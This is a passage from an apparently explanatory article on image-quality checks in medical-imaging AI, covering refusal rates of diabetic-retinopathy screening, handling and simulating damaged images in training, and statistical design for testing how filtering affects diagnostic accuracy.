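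### How IDx-DR's refusal rate rose from 4% to 26%

In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, staff at ten primary care sites photographed people with diabetes after four hours of training. Of the 852 people with a reference diagnosis, the gate refused only 33 (3.9%). Reaching that rate took persistence:

| Attempt on which staff got an acceptable set of photographs | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| First | 64.7% |
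| Second | 8.5% |
| Third | 3.2% |
| Fourth | 19.7% |
| Fifth or sixth | 3.9% |

The jump at the fourth attempt probably comes from the pupil-widening eye drops that the system recommends after three failures. The drops were needed by 23.6% of participants, exactly the share who had not succeeded by then. Trying again without drops helped about 12% of participants, while trying again with them helped twice as many.

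The refusals made little difference to the trial's result because there were so few. Among accepted patients, the system found 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%). Of the 33 patients refused, 10 also had more than mild retinopathy. Counting them, sensitivity would be 83.2% if none of the refused patients were followed up and 88.0% if all were referred, though 23 of those referrals would be unnecessary.

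Of the 73 participants who lacked either an AI result or a reference diagnosis, 48% had a cloudy or ungradable lens, compared with 10% of the others, and 47% were Black, compared with 28% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but comparing those two shares directly gives a p-value of about 0.001. Since 40 of the 73 lacked the reference diagnosis, the quality check can't account for the whole difference.

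A German diabetes hospital got very different results from the same product. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) studied 875 inpatients examined in 2020 and 2021. To imitate a busy practice, they allowed no eye drops and no retakes once the system had rejected a set of images.

| Outcome | Patients | Average age | Average pupil size |
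|---|---|---|---|
| AI result | 555 (63.4%) | 46.4 | 4.28 mm |
| Images refused | 228 (26.1%) | 61.0 | 3.49 mm |
| No images obtained | 92 (10.5%) | 63.9 | 2.65 mm |

The pupil sizes come from a subgroup of 141 patients. Of all patients, 36.6% left without a result. In the 2018 trial, 35.3% needed more than one attempt. The German patients were inpatients at a specialist hospital, so the similarity between the two percentages may be a coincidence. But both studies suggest that a refusal rate depends heavily on what staff do after the first failure.

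Failures were also related to disease, unlike in the invented example. Staff could not get images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Among patients with a result, the AI detected 94.4% of severe retinopathy cases, but its sensitivity and specificity fell for every grade of disease when the team counted all patients examined. Its grade exactly matched the specialist's examination in 54.2% of patients with a result and 34.2% of all patients.

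The gate was not especially strict. Specialists could grade the photographs of about 40 of the 228 patients it refused, roughly one in six, and it accepted about 22 sets that they could not grade. Better training data might have helped the AI read some of those 40 sets, but most of the refused photographs were too poor for the specialists to grade either.

Refusal rates like these are hard to find for commercial radiology tools and are often missing for eye screening too. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found that the studies it covered lacked data on ungradable images. It also cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies left such images out of their results.

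### Gates that miss poor images

A low refusal rate can mean that the photographs are good or that the quality check isn't working. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an AI tool at an Indian health center accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The quality check caught only four of the 50 (8%), so the other 46 went through to diagnosis. The tool in the Danish primary care study refused no images.

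A quality check may catch only the faults its developers expected. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a set of tools built and tested with X-rays from 39 centers in seven countries. Its quality score flagged only 34.0% of poor images, while correctly passing 96.7% of the others. Most of the poor images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one COVID-19 collection. When the team left those images out, the score caught all the remaining poor ones, including blurred and low-contrast X-rays.

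AutoQC is meant to help developers clean datasets by suggesting a subset of images for radiologists to check. It took about 17 seconds per image on a large computer. If it were used to screen images at deployment, its performance would depend on the faults that occur at that site. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays were poor and AutoQC caught 34% of them. It would also reject about 30 good ones, and the share of poor images among those accepted would fall only from 10% to 7%.

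Another problem is that some faults are too rare to provide enough real examples for training a quality check. In *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that measures whether the heart looks enlarged on a chest X-ray and drafts a sentence for the report. It first screens out images that a radiologist would want retaken. The team searched 75,216 X-rays by hand and found only 22 such images, mostly with severe cropping, distortion or missing anatomy. That was too few for training, so they made 500 artificial examples and kept real ones for testing.

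The gate caught 17 of 20 real poor images (85%). Its overall accuracy was 99.2%, but accepting every image would have scored 98.0%, because 1,000 of the 1,020 test images were normal. It wrongly flagged about 5 of those 1,000. At that rate, it would reject about 1,900 good images from the full collection of 377,100, or more than 20 for each of the 83 images the team eventually confirmed as poor.

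Zhu and colleagues call the quality check a potential weak spot because a poor image that passes it continues to the next step, but they expect little overall harm because such images are rare. That is reasonable for the extreme faults they looked for. However, a check that catches only extreme faults would not protect a model whose training filter had also removed ordinary blur.

Their system also runs a later check, discarding the result if the program that outlines the heart and lungs finds no heart or no lungs. *Progress in the Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence for Left Ventricle Analysis*, a review of heart MRI, likewise distinguishes checks on the image before analysis from checks on the output afterward. An output check can catch a damaged image that passed the image check, but only if the output looks wrong, so it would miss a believable but incorrect heart measurement.

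### When staff can retake the image

A quality check works best while the patient is still in the room. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance* (2026) proposes flagging poor X-rays before they reach the hospital's archive, so the technologist can correct the problem immediately. This could spare patients delays and some repeat imaging. But each retaken X-ray adds radiation, so a check that rejects many good images exposes patients to radiation for no benefit. Retaking a retinal photograph mainly adds time.

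Retakes help only if something can change between attempts. A technologist can straighten a rotated patient or move a cable off the chest. A second CT scan of someone with a metal hip will show the same streaks if the settings are the same, and a patient with a severe tremor may move just as much during a second MRI. In an emergency, doctors may have to treat the patient before anyone can repeat the scan. If the quality check rejects the image in these cases, the hospital needs someone available to read it.

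Nobody can retake an archived image. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that can screen large MRI archives for artifacts and for scans that don't match their recorded settings. Flagging these scans lets researchers examine them or choose a different analysis. If researchers simply exclude them, the check becomes another filter and can remove the same groups of patients.

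### Taking better images in the first place

Some clinicians would rather fix the problem when the image is taken. Commenting in The Hospitalist on an AI eye-screening program at Temple University, an expert named Lim said that photographers need both initial training and monitoring to avoid ungradable images, and called the problem "fixable." Better images reduce both errors and refusals, and they also help human readers.

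The German study gives this view some support. One medical student's refusal rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to 0% on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a 196-day break. This is one person's record, with only 86 patients in all. Over the whole study, the gate refused images from roughly a quarter of each main examiner's patients. But one nurse failed to get any images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%, while the student got images from every patient.

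Some hospitals could take much better X-rays. *Call to Action*, which argues for better resources for X-ray technologists, found problems in 231 of 500 portable chest X-rays at one institution. An object covered part of the anatomy in about half of the 231, and part of the anatomy was missing from the image in about half. The night shift took 48% of the X-rays with problems, although that may partly reflect how many X-rays each shift took.

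Many of these faults are avoidable, and a developer who can get clinics to prevent them makes artifacts less common and reduces the harm from filtering. But staff training can't prevent damage caused by a patient's cataract or tremor. As staff eliminate the avoidable faults, a larger share of the remaining damaged images will probably come from patients whose condition causes the damage, and a quality check would still reject those images.

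## What can be done with damaged images instead of deleting them?

If damaged images will keep arriving, a developer can train the model to read them. The most direct way is to collect more of them, as was done with the varied video frames for the Barrett's detector. A developer limited to an existing collection can change how much damaged images count in training, find better labels for them, make artificial examples, or repair the damage.

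### Giving images different weights

Training normally reduces the average error over all the training images. A developer can make some images count more than others by giving each one a weight:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on image $i$, $w_i$ is that image's weight, and $\theta$ represents the model's adjustable numbers. Ordinary training gives every image a weight of 1, and deleting an image is the same as giving it a weight of 0. Drawing images for training in proportion to their weights has the same effect, on average, as weighting their errors.

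The right weight for damaged images can be high when they are more common in use than in training. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training images (5%) are damaged, compared with 20% of the images in use. To match the mix in use, each damaged image needs a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each clean one 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. Doubtful labels are a reason to lower the weight on damaged images. By the earlier formula, a label with a 10% chance of error keeps 80% of its value, which would reduce the weight from 4 to 3.2.

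| Choice | Weight of a damaged image | Weight of a clean image | Damaged images' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Count half | 0.5 | 1 | 2.6% |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Match the mix in use | 4 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Match, allowing for doubtful labels | 3.2 | 0.84 | 16.7% |

Fifty images with a weight of 4 are less useful than 200 different images. By a common estimate, a weighted set is equivalent to $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ equally weighted images, which is about 680 for the fourth row. The model can also fit a few heavily weighted patients too closely, as may have happened in Tang and colleagues' prostate experiment.

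Weighting images differently loses much of its effect if training continues until the network fits every image perfectly. The total error is then zero for any positive weights, so the network can memorize a wrong label on an image with a weight of 0.1 as completely as on an image with a weight of 1. Stopping training earlier reduces this problem.

There is little direct evidence on weighting images by quality. Parreño Centeno and colleagues listed down-weighting as a possible use of their artifact maps, along with exclusion, ranking and review, but did not test it. Koyama and colleagues found that adding only a quarter of the weak eye scans brought most of the benefit, which hints that low weights might be enough. Keeping all the weak scans at a quarter of the usual weight would preserve more variety, but they did not try this.

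### Replacing the label or doing without it

An image with a doubtful label can still be useful, because a better label is sometimes available from a biopsy, a later examination or a second image. In Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss*, staff who noticed motion in a brain scan scanned the patient again within 30 minutes. The team used these pairs to train a repair network, but a radiologist could also read the good scan and use that reading to label the damaged one. The annotators of the bad-weather driving images similarly used clear-day views of the same road to label them.

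A damaged image without a reliable diagnosis can still help in self-supervised learning, which trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. For example, a developer can hide part of a scan and train the network to fill it in. The developer then trains the network for diagnosis using only images with trusted labels.

Another option is to label images by quality, because a person can see that a scan is blurred without knowing what disease it shows. Guo and colleagues trained a network to separate 428 motion-damaged brain scans from 428 clean ones, without needing a diagnosis for any of them. It correctly classified 94.2% of the scans held back for validation. They then used its learned features to guide their repair network's training, which raised the structural similarity (SSIM) between repaired and repeat scans from 0.613 to 0.664 at the main hospital and from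 0.663 to 0.680 at another.

Label-free training can make a network familiar with motion, but it doesn't show the network which motion-damaged scans contain bleeding. To teach that, the developer still needs some damaged scans with correct diagnoses, or a convincing substitute.

### How to add motion to a clean MRI scan

One substitute is to damage clean images whose labels are already reliable. For MRI, the developer does this in the frequency data from which the computer builds the image. The scanner collects these data in lines, one after another. If the head shifts by $d$ pixels along an image $N$ pixels wide, the measurement $S(k)$ at frequency $k$ becomes

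$$S'(k) = S(k)\,e^{-2\pi i k d/N}$$

Each wave keeps its strength but changes position. With 256 pixels and a shift of 2 pixels, the wave at $k=1$ moves by 2.8° of its cycle. The wave at $k=64$ moves by 180°, so its peaks fall where its troughs were. If every line had the same shift, the whole image would move by 2 pixels. Artifacts appear when some lines come from before the movement and others from after it.

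A simple simulation has four steps:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to a clean image to get its frequency data.
2. Choose when the head moves and by how much.
3. Change the phase of every line that the scanner would have measured after that moment. If the head also turns, rotate those frequency data by the same angle.
4. Transform the altered data back into an image.

An early version, *FRNET* (2019), applied random shifts to the frequency data while training a network to separate brain from skull in images of infants. The researchers found that this made the network more reliable on images both with and without artifacts.

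The timing of the movement affects what the artifact looks like. According to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025), regular movements such as breathing produce separate ghost images, while irregular ones produce diffuse noise. The order in which the scanner collects the lines determines which frequencies a movement affects, so the simulator in *MoSAIK* (2026) follows the scanner's real timing. It adds between 1 and 32 movements to each scan.

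*MoSAIK* simulated a million damaged examples from about 1,700 clean slices. The slices came from only 22 patients and 31 phantoms (objects made for testing scanners). That may be enough for a network that corrects motion, but a diagnostic network would need many more patients and diseases, which simulating damage doesn't supply.

### How much simulated damage helps

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, tested simulated damage on 12 medical datasets, including X-rays, skin photographs and microscope images. They grouped the damage into five families: digital faults such as compression, noise, blur, color changes, and faults specific to one kind of image, such as air bubbles on a slide. A network trained on clean images had an average AUC of 84.1% on damaged ones. The table shows how many points different alterations to the training images added:

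| Alterations in training | Average gain, 12 datasets | Gain on one tissue dataset |
|---|---|---|
| General changes to color, sharpness and so on (RandAugment) | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Simulated damage, leaving out the family used in the test | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Simulated damage from every family | 9.2 | 9.3 |

More than half of the average gain disappeared when the test used a family of damage that was missing from training, and almost all of it disappeared on the tissue images. In that test, the general method, which required no knowledge of medical imaging, worked about as well as the simulation. So the simulation has to include the kind of damage that will occur in use. The comparison covered only damaged test images, so it doesn't show whether the added damage made the network worse on clean ones.

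*RoMIA*, a 2023 framework for chest X-rays, had a harder test because the damage was real. Doctors in places without specialists sometimes photograph an X-ray with a phone and send the picture to someone else. Six networks trained on the original digital X-rays had AUCs 10% to 14% lower on such photographs. The researchers added simulated glare, tilt and moiré (false stripes that can appear in photos of screens) to some of the training images. They then trained the networks further on 500 X-rays from another source mixed with the originals, and removed some of the finest detail from each image before classifying it.

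Together, these steps raised the AUC by 3% to 5%, recovering roughly a third of the loss, and reduced wrong classifications by an average of 22.6%. The gain on other photographs may be smaller, because the three simulated faults were those that had worked best on this collection.

Simulated damage is now common in training. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025) reports a competition on heart scans blurred by breathing, in which many teams added simulated motion to their training data. Some used a method that searches for the alteration the network handles worst and trains the network on it. Every team used extensive augmentation of some kind, so the results can't show how much the simulated motion contributed.

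Training on damaged images can improve accuracy on them but also lead to more missed disease. In *A Noise-Aware Robustness Evaluation Framework for Breast Cancer Classification in Ultrasound Imaging*, Arriz-Jorquiera, Bakht and colleagues (2026) trained a small network and a larger one, Inception V3, on a public collection of 780 breast ultrasound scans. Severe Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, cut the small network's accuracy from about 72% to 46%. Training on images with the same noise brought it back to 72%. But on those noisy images, noise training lowered the share of cancers that both networks recognized, even as it raised their accuracy.

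As in the Barrett's example, fewer false alarms can raise accuracy even when a model misses more cancers. This may have happened with the small network, since severe noise had made it classify more harmless lesions as malignant. The explanation fits Inception V3 less well, because noise had already made it miss more cancers. A lower decision threshold might catch some of the missed cancers but cause more false alarms.

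The experiment's exact figures are uncertain because the team also used drawings of the lesions' outlines as separate images, and did not keep each drawing with its scan when dividing the data into training and test sets. The network could therefore have been trained on the outline of a lesion and then tested on the same lesion.

### Why real damage can be harder

A simulator produces only the faults its designers included. A two-dimensional simulation like *MoSAIK*'s can shift and turn the head within a slice, but can't reproduce a nod that brings different tissue into the slice. *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction* (2025) models off-center turns and random variation, but warns that simulated motion may be too simple compared with movement in living patients.

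Motion simulation starts with clean scans, which come mostly from people who could keep still. The simulated scans therefore underrepresent confused or very young patients, whose brains and diseases may look different.

Simulating damage can also make the label wrong. The damaged image keeps the label of the clean one, but strong simulated motion can erase a small bleed. The model then trains on a scan labeled "bleeding" in which no bleeding is visible. Developers can limit this by simulating milder damage or by checking whether an expert can still see the finding.

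Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of damage directly. They trained the same basic repair network on simulated pairs, on real pairs, and on both. The figures are the SSIM between the repaired scan and a good repeat scan:

| Training pairs | Main hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.569 | 0.624 |
| Real | 0.589 | 0.642 |
| Both | 0.613 | 0.663 |

The full training set contained 176 real pairs and 784 simulated ones. If the first two networks used those sets, the real pairs gave better results with less than a quarter as many examples. Adding simulated pairs to real ones still improved the scores at both hospitals. The team's simulator was fairly crude. It added random phase errors and left out some of the frequency data, but didn't model a head moving at a particular moment. A simulator that follows the scanner's timing might have done better.

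These differences are easy to miss if both training and testing use simulated damage. *Assessing Lesion Segmentation Bias of Neural Networks on Motion Corrupted Brain MRI* (2020) compared networks trained with and without simulated motion, but the damage in its test scans was also simulated. *Motion Artifact-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning for 3D Brain MRI Motion Artifact Reduction* (2026) used a more demanding design. Its training scans contained simulated movements of up to 2 mm and 2°, while its tests went up to 7 mm and 7°. It also reserved a separate collection of scans with real motion for validation.

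### Pasting real artifacts into clean images

Developers can avoid simulating the appearance of an artifact by cutting out a real one and pasting it onto a clean image. Parreño Centeno and colleagues did this with microscope slides of breast cancer, for a network that outlines tumor and stroma, the supporting tissue around it. They had outlined pen marks, folds, dust and other artifacts on other slides by hand. During training, they rotated and resized these pieces, then pasted them onto about half of the image tiles, aiming to cover 5% to 35% of each one. Each new pixel was a blend:

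$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,a$$

where $x$ is the original pixel, $a$ is the artifact's pixel, and $\alpha$ falls gradually from 1 to 0 at the edge of the piece. The reference outlines of tumor and stroma stayed the same.

The improvement might have come from covering part of the image with anything at all, so the team also tried two other coverings. One was a patch of the tile's average color with some noise, a method called random erasing. The other was clean tissue. In the severe test, pasted artifacts covered about 30% of each tile:

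| What the team pasted during training | Average Dice score in the severe test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.836 |
| Clean tissue | 0.844 |
| Average color with noise | 0.852 |
| Real artifacts | 0.896 |

Pasting real artifacts gave the best result in all three training runs. The method brought a large gain in the severe test and did not appear to hurt performance on the same tiles without pasted artifacts, where the network scored 0.914 whether or not it had trained with the artifacts. The gain was about the same when the team kept the large pretrained part of the network fixed and trained only the small part that draws the outlines, so a developer who can't retrain a large model could still use the method.

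The test artifacts came from different slides, but the team pasted them in the same way as those in training, so the network may have partly learned to ignore the marks of pasting, such as softened edges. A program estimated that natural artifacts covered at least 0.5% of each of the 288 test tiles. On the unaltered tiles, the network did no better after training with pasted artifacts. This is weak evidence against the method, because 0.5% is very little and a score of 0.914 leaves limited room for improvement. Still, the large gain has so far appeared only with pasted artifacts.

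The comparison with clean tissue was also slightly unequal, since the clean pieces came from a smaller selection and were originally smaller. Random erasing is the better comparison because it used the same shapes and positions as the real artifacts. It recovered about a quarter of the gain.

Pasting artifacts from damaged images onto clean ones works for those that sit on top of the image, such as pen marks and dust. It is less suitable for blur, because a blurred piece from another slide shows that slide's tissue and leaves the tissue around it sharp. Pasting can't reproduce motion in an MRI scan, because the movement affects the whole image. Labels also need care when a pasted artifact hides tissue. If a pen mark covers part of a large tumor, the network can use the surrounding tissue to complete the outline, but it can't infer the only cancer cells in a tile that way if the mark covers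 them.

### Repairing the image first

Another approach is to repair damaged images before giving them to the diagnostic model. Developers have to do this in use as well as in training. If they repair only the training images, the model has the same problem as one trained on filtered data.

Information theory puts a limit on what repair can achieve. If $Y$ is the disease, $X$ the damaged image and $f(X)$ the repaired one, then

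$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

where $I$ measures how much an image reduces uncertainty about the disease. A repair network adds general knowledge of what brains or bones look like, but no new facts about this patient. It can still help a model that trained on clean images by making a damaged scan look more like them. If a bleed left no trace in the damaged image, however, the network can only guess whether it was there.

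Guo and colleagues' repair network made many scans easier to read. Two radiologists rated how clearly seven normal brain structures appeared, from 1 to 5, and treated a score below 3 as a reason to repeat the scan. After repair, the share needing a repeat fell from 51.5% to 27.8%. The team writes that some of the lost information can't be recovered and that larger studies are needed to check whether subtle lesions survive the repair. That check is important because a network could produce a clear boundary between gray and white matter and still erase a small lesion beside it.

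A general image generator can do much worse. Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, asked OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove printed labels and other marks around the hand from 200 children's X-rays. Doctors use such X-rays to judge how mature a child's bones are. The team gave the original and edited images to networks that estimate bone age and sex:

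| Measure | Original X-rays | Edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in bone age | 6.3 months | 30.1 months |
| AUC for the child's sex | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The edited images looked realistic, but the generator had changed the bones, in some cases closing the growth plates that are still open in younger children. The bone-age estimates were 28 months too high on average. Subtracting this bias and rescaling the estimates still left an average error of 19.6 months. The changes were also inconsistent, with estimates from three edits of the same X-ray typically varying by about 9 months.

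Matsuoka and colleagues describe the edits as confined to areas outside the hand, but only the written instruction set that limit, and the settings allowed the generator to redraw the whole image. A tool that can alter only the pixels under a label would leave the bones unchanged. The result is therefore strong evidence against unrestricted editing, but much weaker evidence against repair limited to a marked area.

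Even limited repair is risky when the artifact covers the part that matters, as metal implants do on X-rays of the spine. Yesil (2026), in *AI struggles with external spinal implant scans*, describes a tool from a study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* that erases the metal and fills in the bone behind it. Another program then outlines the vertebrae and measures the angles between them. These were the results with and without the repair for X-rays from the developers' own hospital and from another:

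| | Own hospital, no repair | Own hospital, repair | Other hospital, no repair | Other hospital, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays rejected | 95 | 34 | 110 | 38 |
| Error in the angle between the two lowest lumbar vertebrae measured (L4 and L5) | 15.6° to 16.2° | 4.7° | 14.2° to 14.5° | 9.5° to 9.7° |

Rejections fell by about 65% at both hospitals, but the error in the angle fell by about 70% at the first and only 33% at the second. The second improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Yesil considers an error of nearly 10° too large for surgeons to rely on. After the repair, the software accepted more of the second hospital's X-rays, but the measurements were still inaccurate, so a quality check after the repair could pass many images that a person should review.

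Showing the reader both the original and the repaired image reduces the risk from invented or missing findings, but doesn't help when an automatic system passes only the repaired image to the next program.

### How to sort damaged images

A program can do the first round of sorting. Parreño Centeno and colleagues built one that was poor at tracing the exact edges of artifacts, with average Dice scores of 0.41 to 0.46 on held-out slides. But when they applied the same rule for keeping or rejecting tiles to its estimates and to hand-drawn outlines, the decisions agreed 89% to 94% of the time. The rule still needs checking, because a pathologist considered many of the rejected tiles usable.

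The developer can then sort the images in this order:

1. **Is there anything relevant in the image?** Delete blank images and pictures of the wrong object.
2. **Where did the label come from?** Keep it if it came from a biopsy, another reliable test or a clear image. If someone read it from the damaged image, look for one of those sources and relabel the image if the answer differs.
3. **If there is no better source, how often is the label wrong?** Have several experts read a sample, including some damaged images whose answers are known from elsewhere. If the errors are about equally common in both directions, down-weight the images. If readers mostly make one kind of error, remove the labels and use the images only for training that needs none.
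4. **Can a model still find the disease?** Train it on some images with this kind of damage and test it on others. If it does no better than chance with enough examples, delete the group from diagnostic training.
5. **Is there another reason for deletion?** Check for shortcuts and damaged target images, the remaining two of the four conditions that can justify it.
6. **Are such images rarer in training than in use?** Keep the remaining images, and raise their weights or add simulated or pasted examples if they are.

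Suppose a filter would have removed 100 brain scans because of motion. The developer might sort them like this:

| What the developer finds | Scans | Decision | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable label from another test | 45 | Keep | 1 |
| A clear repeat scan that gives a different answer | 20 | Relabel | 1 |
| No better source, with labels wrong about 15% of the time in either direction | 25 | Down-weight | 0.7 |
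| No visible sign of disease that a model can learn from | 10 | Delete | 0 |

The 90 scans left in training have the same total weight as 82.5 scans whose labels are certain, whereas the filter would have removed them all. If motion artifacts are twice as common in use as in the training set, the developer can roughly double these weights. Recording the decisions in a separate file is safer than erasing the images, because a scan that is useless for one task may still be useful for another.

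## How should the effect of filtering be tested and reported?

A developer who has recorded which images a filter would remove can measure the filter's effect by training the same model with and without them. But removing images also makes the training set smaller and some kinds of patients rarer, so a good test has to separate these effects from the effect of image quality. The test also needs many damaged images from people with the disease, and these can be hard to find.

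### Three training sets and one test

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training images, of which 1,000 are damaged. Three training sets can separate the effects:

| Training set | Damaged images | Clean images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Filtered | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Matched | 1,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |

For the matched set, the developer keeps the damaged images and deletes 1,000 clean ones instead. The developer matches each deleted image to a damaged one that the filter removes, by diagnosis, hospital, scanner and approximate patient age. The filtered and matched sets are then the same size and have nearly the same mix of patients, so they differ mainly in image quality.

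The difference in score between the models trained on the full and filtered sets is the total effect of filtering, which the developer needs for the break-even formula. The matched set helps to explain that effect. If the models trained on the full, filtered and matched sets score 75%, 60% and 74% on damaged test images, the filtered model does badly because it was trained without damaged images. If the scores are 75%, 60% and 61%, the loss comes from having fewer images or fewer patients of certain kinds, and adding clean images of similar patients might repair it.

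Matching isn't always possible. In the glioblastoma study, a developer building a matched set would soon run out of clean Gothenburg images to delete. The developer could still measure the total effect of filtering, but couldn't separate the effect of image quality from the effect of the hospital.

All three models should train for the same number of steps. If the developer instead fixes the number of passes through the data, the filtered model gets 10% fewer updates and may do worse for that reason alone. The models should also share one unfiltered validation set for choosing when to stop training and where to set the decision threshold. An extra run with a filtered validation set can show whether making those choices on clean images does further harm.

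Chance in training is another possible explanation for a difference. A network usually starts from random weights and receives its images in random order, and a number called the random seed controls both. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, and the developer trains $n$ models on each set, the 95% margin on the difference between two averages is roughly

$$1.96 \times s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

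In Parreño Centeno and colleagues' lung experiment, $s$ was 3.8 points for one training rule. With three runs on each set, that gives a margin of about ±6 points, and the true margin is wider because three runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. Reaching ±2 points would take 28 runs on each set, or five if $s$ were only 1.5 points. For the matched set, each run should also delete a new random selection of clean images, since a single selection might happen to include especially useful ones.

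The test should use consecutive images, meaning every image that would have reached the model over some period. This prevents the developer from making the test easier, even by accident. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI-based medical devices, recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. The reference answers for damaged images should come from a source other than those images, such as a biopsy. If there is no such source, the developer may have to leave an image out of the score, but should report how many were left out.

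Someone who hasn't seen the models' answers should sort the test images by quality, because a rater who knows that a model got an image wrong might be more inclined to call that image poor. The team should also fix the quality cut-off before the test, since trying several and reporting the most favorable one can create a difference by chance.

### How many damaged images the test needs

The expert-trained Barrett's detector had a sensitivity of 47% on low-quality frames. Suppose another team finds the same sensitivity in a test with 30 damaged images from people with the disease. The 95% margin around a sensitivity $s$ measured on $n$ diseased cases is approximately

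$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 30 images, the margin of error is ±18 points, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 29% to 65%. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points takes about 385 images.

These images are rare in a consecutive series. If 5% of images are damaged and 10% of patients have the disease, and the two are unrelated, only 1 image in 200 is both damaged and diseased:

| Damaged images with disease | 95% margin | Consecutive images needed |
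|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 6,000 |
| 96 | ±10 points | 19,200 |
| 385 | ±5 points | 77,000 |

A hospital that takes 100 such images a day would need more than two years to collect 77,000. The number needed depends on how often damage and disease occur together. If damage is twice as common among diseased patients, 38,500 images are enough. In the Danish stroke scans, only 3 of 775 showed both motion and bleeding, and a test at that rate would need about 99,000.

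False alarms are much easier to measure than missed disease, because most damaged images come from healthy people. At the same rates, a series of about 8,600 images contains 385 damaged images without disease. A developer can therefore learn whether filtering has raised false alarms on damaged images long before learning whether it has caused more missed disease.

Comparing two models takes fewer images if both read the same ones. The FDA recommends this kind of comparison for diagnostic devices, because different sets of patients can differ in difficulty. Suppose the filtered model finds 14 of the 30 diseased cases and the unfiltered model finds 20:

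| | Unfiltered model finds it | Unfiltered model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model finds it | 12 | 2 |
| Filtered model misses it | 8 | 8 |

Only the ten cases on which the models disagree help show which is better. Eight favored the unfiltered model and two the filtered one. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so a difference of 20 points in sensitivity isn't convincing with 30 cases. If the pattern of disagreement stayed the same, the developer would need about 113 cases to measure the difference to within ±10 points, or about 181 for each model if the models were tested on separate patients.

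Several images of one patient are worth less than the same number from different patients. The FDA warns that ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow. If each patient supplies $m$ images and the model's results on them have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of images has to be divided by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 385 images give only about as much information as 128 images from different patients, and the margin grows from ±5 to about ±9 points. Running more random seeds doesn't reduce this margin, because every run is tested on the same patients.

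### Enriched test sets

A developer who can't label 77,000 images can build an enriched test set, which deliberately contains a larger share of damaged or diseased cases than the model will meet in use. This gives precise results for rare groups, but the overall score is misleading until the developer reweights it. The earlier formula for accuracy at deployment extends to any number of groups, where $A_j$ is the accuracy in group $j$ and $\pi_j$ is that group's share of the images in use:

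$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_j \pi_j A_j$$

In this invented example, the test has 400 images in each of four groups, and the shares in use are those from the sample-size calculation:

| Group | Share of test | Share in use | Filtered model correct | Unfiltered model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, diseased | 25% | 0.5% | 47% | 67% |
| Damaged, healthy | 25% | 4.5% | 80% | 85% |
| Clean, diseased | 25% | 9.5% | 90% | 89% |
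| Clean, healthy | 25% | 85.5% | 92% | 91% |
| All, unweighted | | | 77.3% | 83.0% |
| All, reweighted to use | | | 91.0% | 90.4% |

The unfiltered model is almost 6 points more accurate in the test, but the filtered model would be slightly more accurate in use. At a hospital where 20% of images are damaged, the same results give an accuracy of 88.8% for the filtered model and 89.3% for the unfiltered one. The developer can therefore run one enriched test and reweight the results for each hospital, provided the accuracy within each group is about the same at every hospital.

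Enriching the test set makes the estimate of overall accuracy less precise. With 400 images in each group, the margin on either model's reweighted accuracy is more than ±2 points, nearly all of it from the clean, healthy group. The 0.6-point difference in the example is much too small for this test to confirm. A consecutive series of 1,600 images would give a margin of ±1.4 points, but it would contain only about eight damaged images with disease. A developer who wants to measure both overall accuracy and accuracy on damaged images needs an enriched set for the damaged images and a large ordinary sample for the rest.

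The developer also has to estimate the weights. Estimating a 5% rate of damage to within 1 percentage point requires rating the quality of about 1,800 consecutive images, but not diagnosing them. Estimating how often damage occurs among diseased patients takes more work, because those 1,800 images would include only about 180 diseased patients. For the AUC, the developer has to weight individual images instead of averaging the groups. In the example, a damaged, diseased image would get a weight of 0.5/25 = 0.02, and a clean, healthy one 85.5/25 = 3.42.

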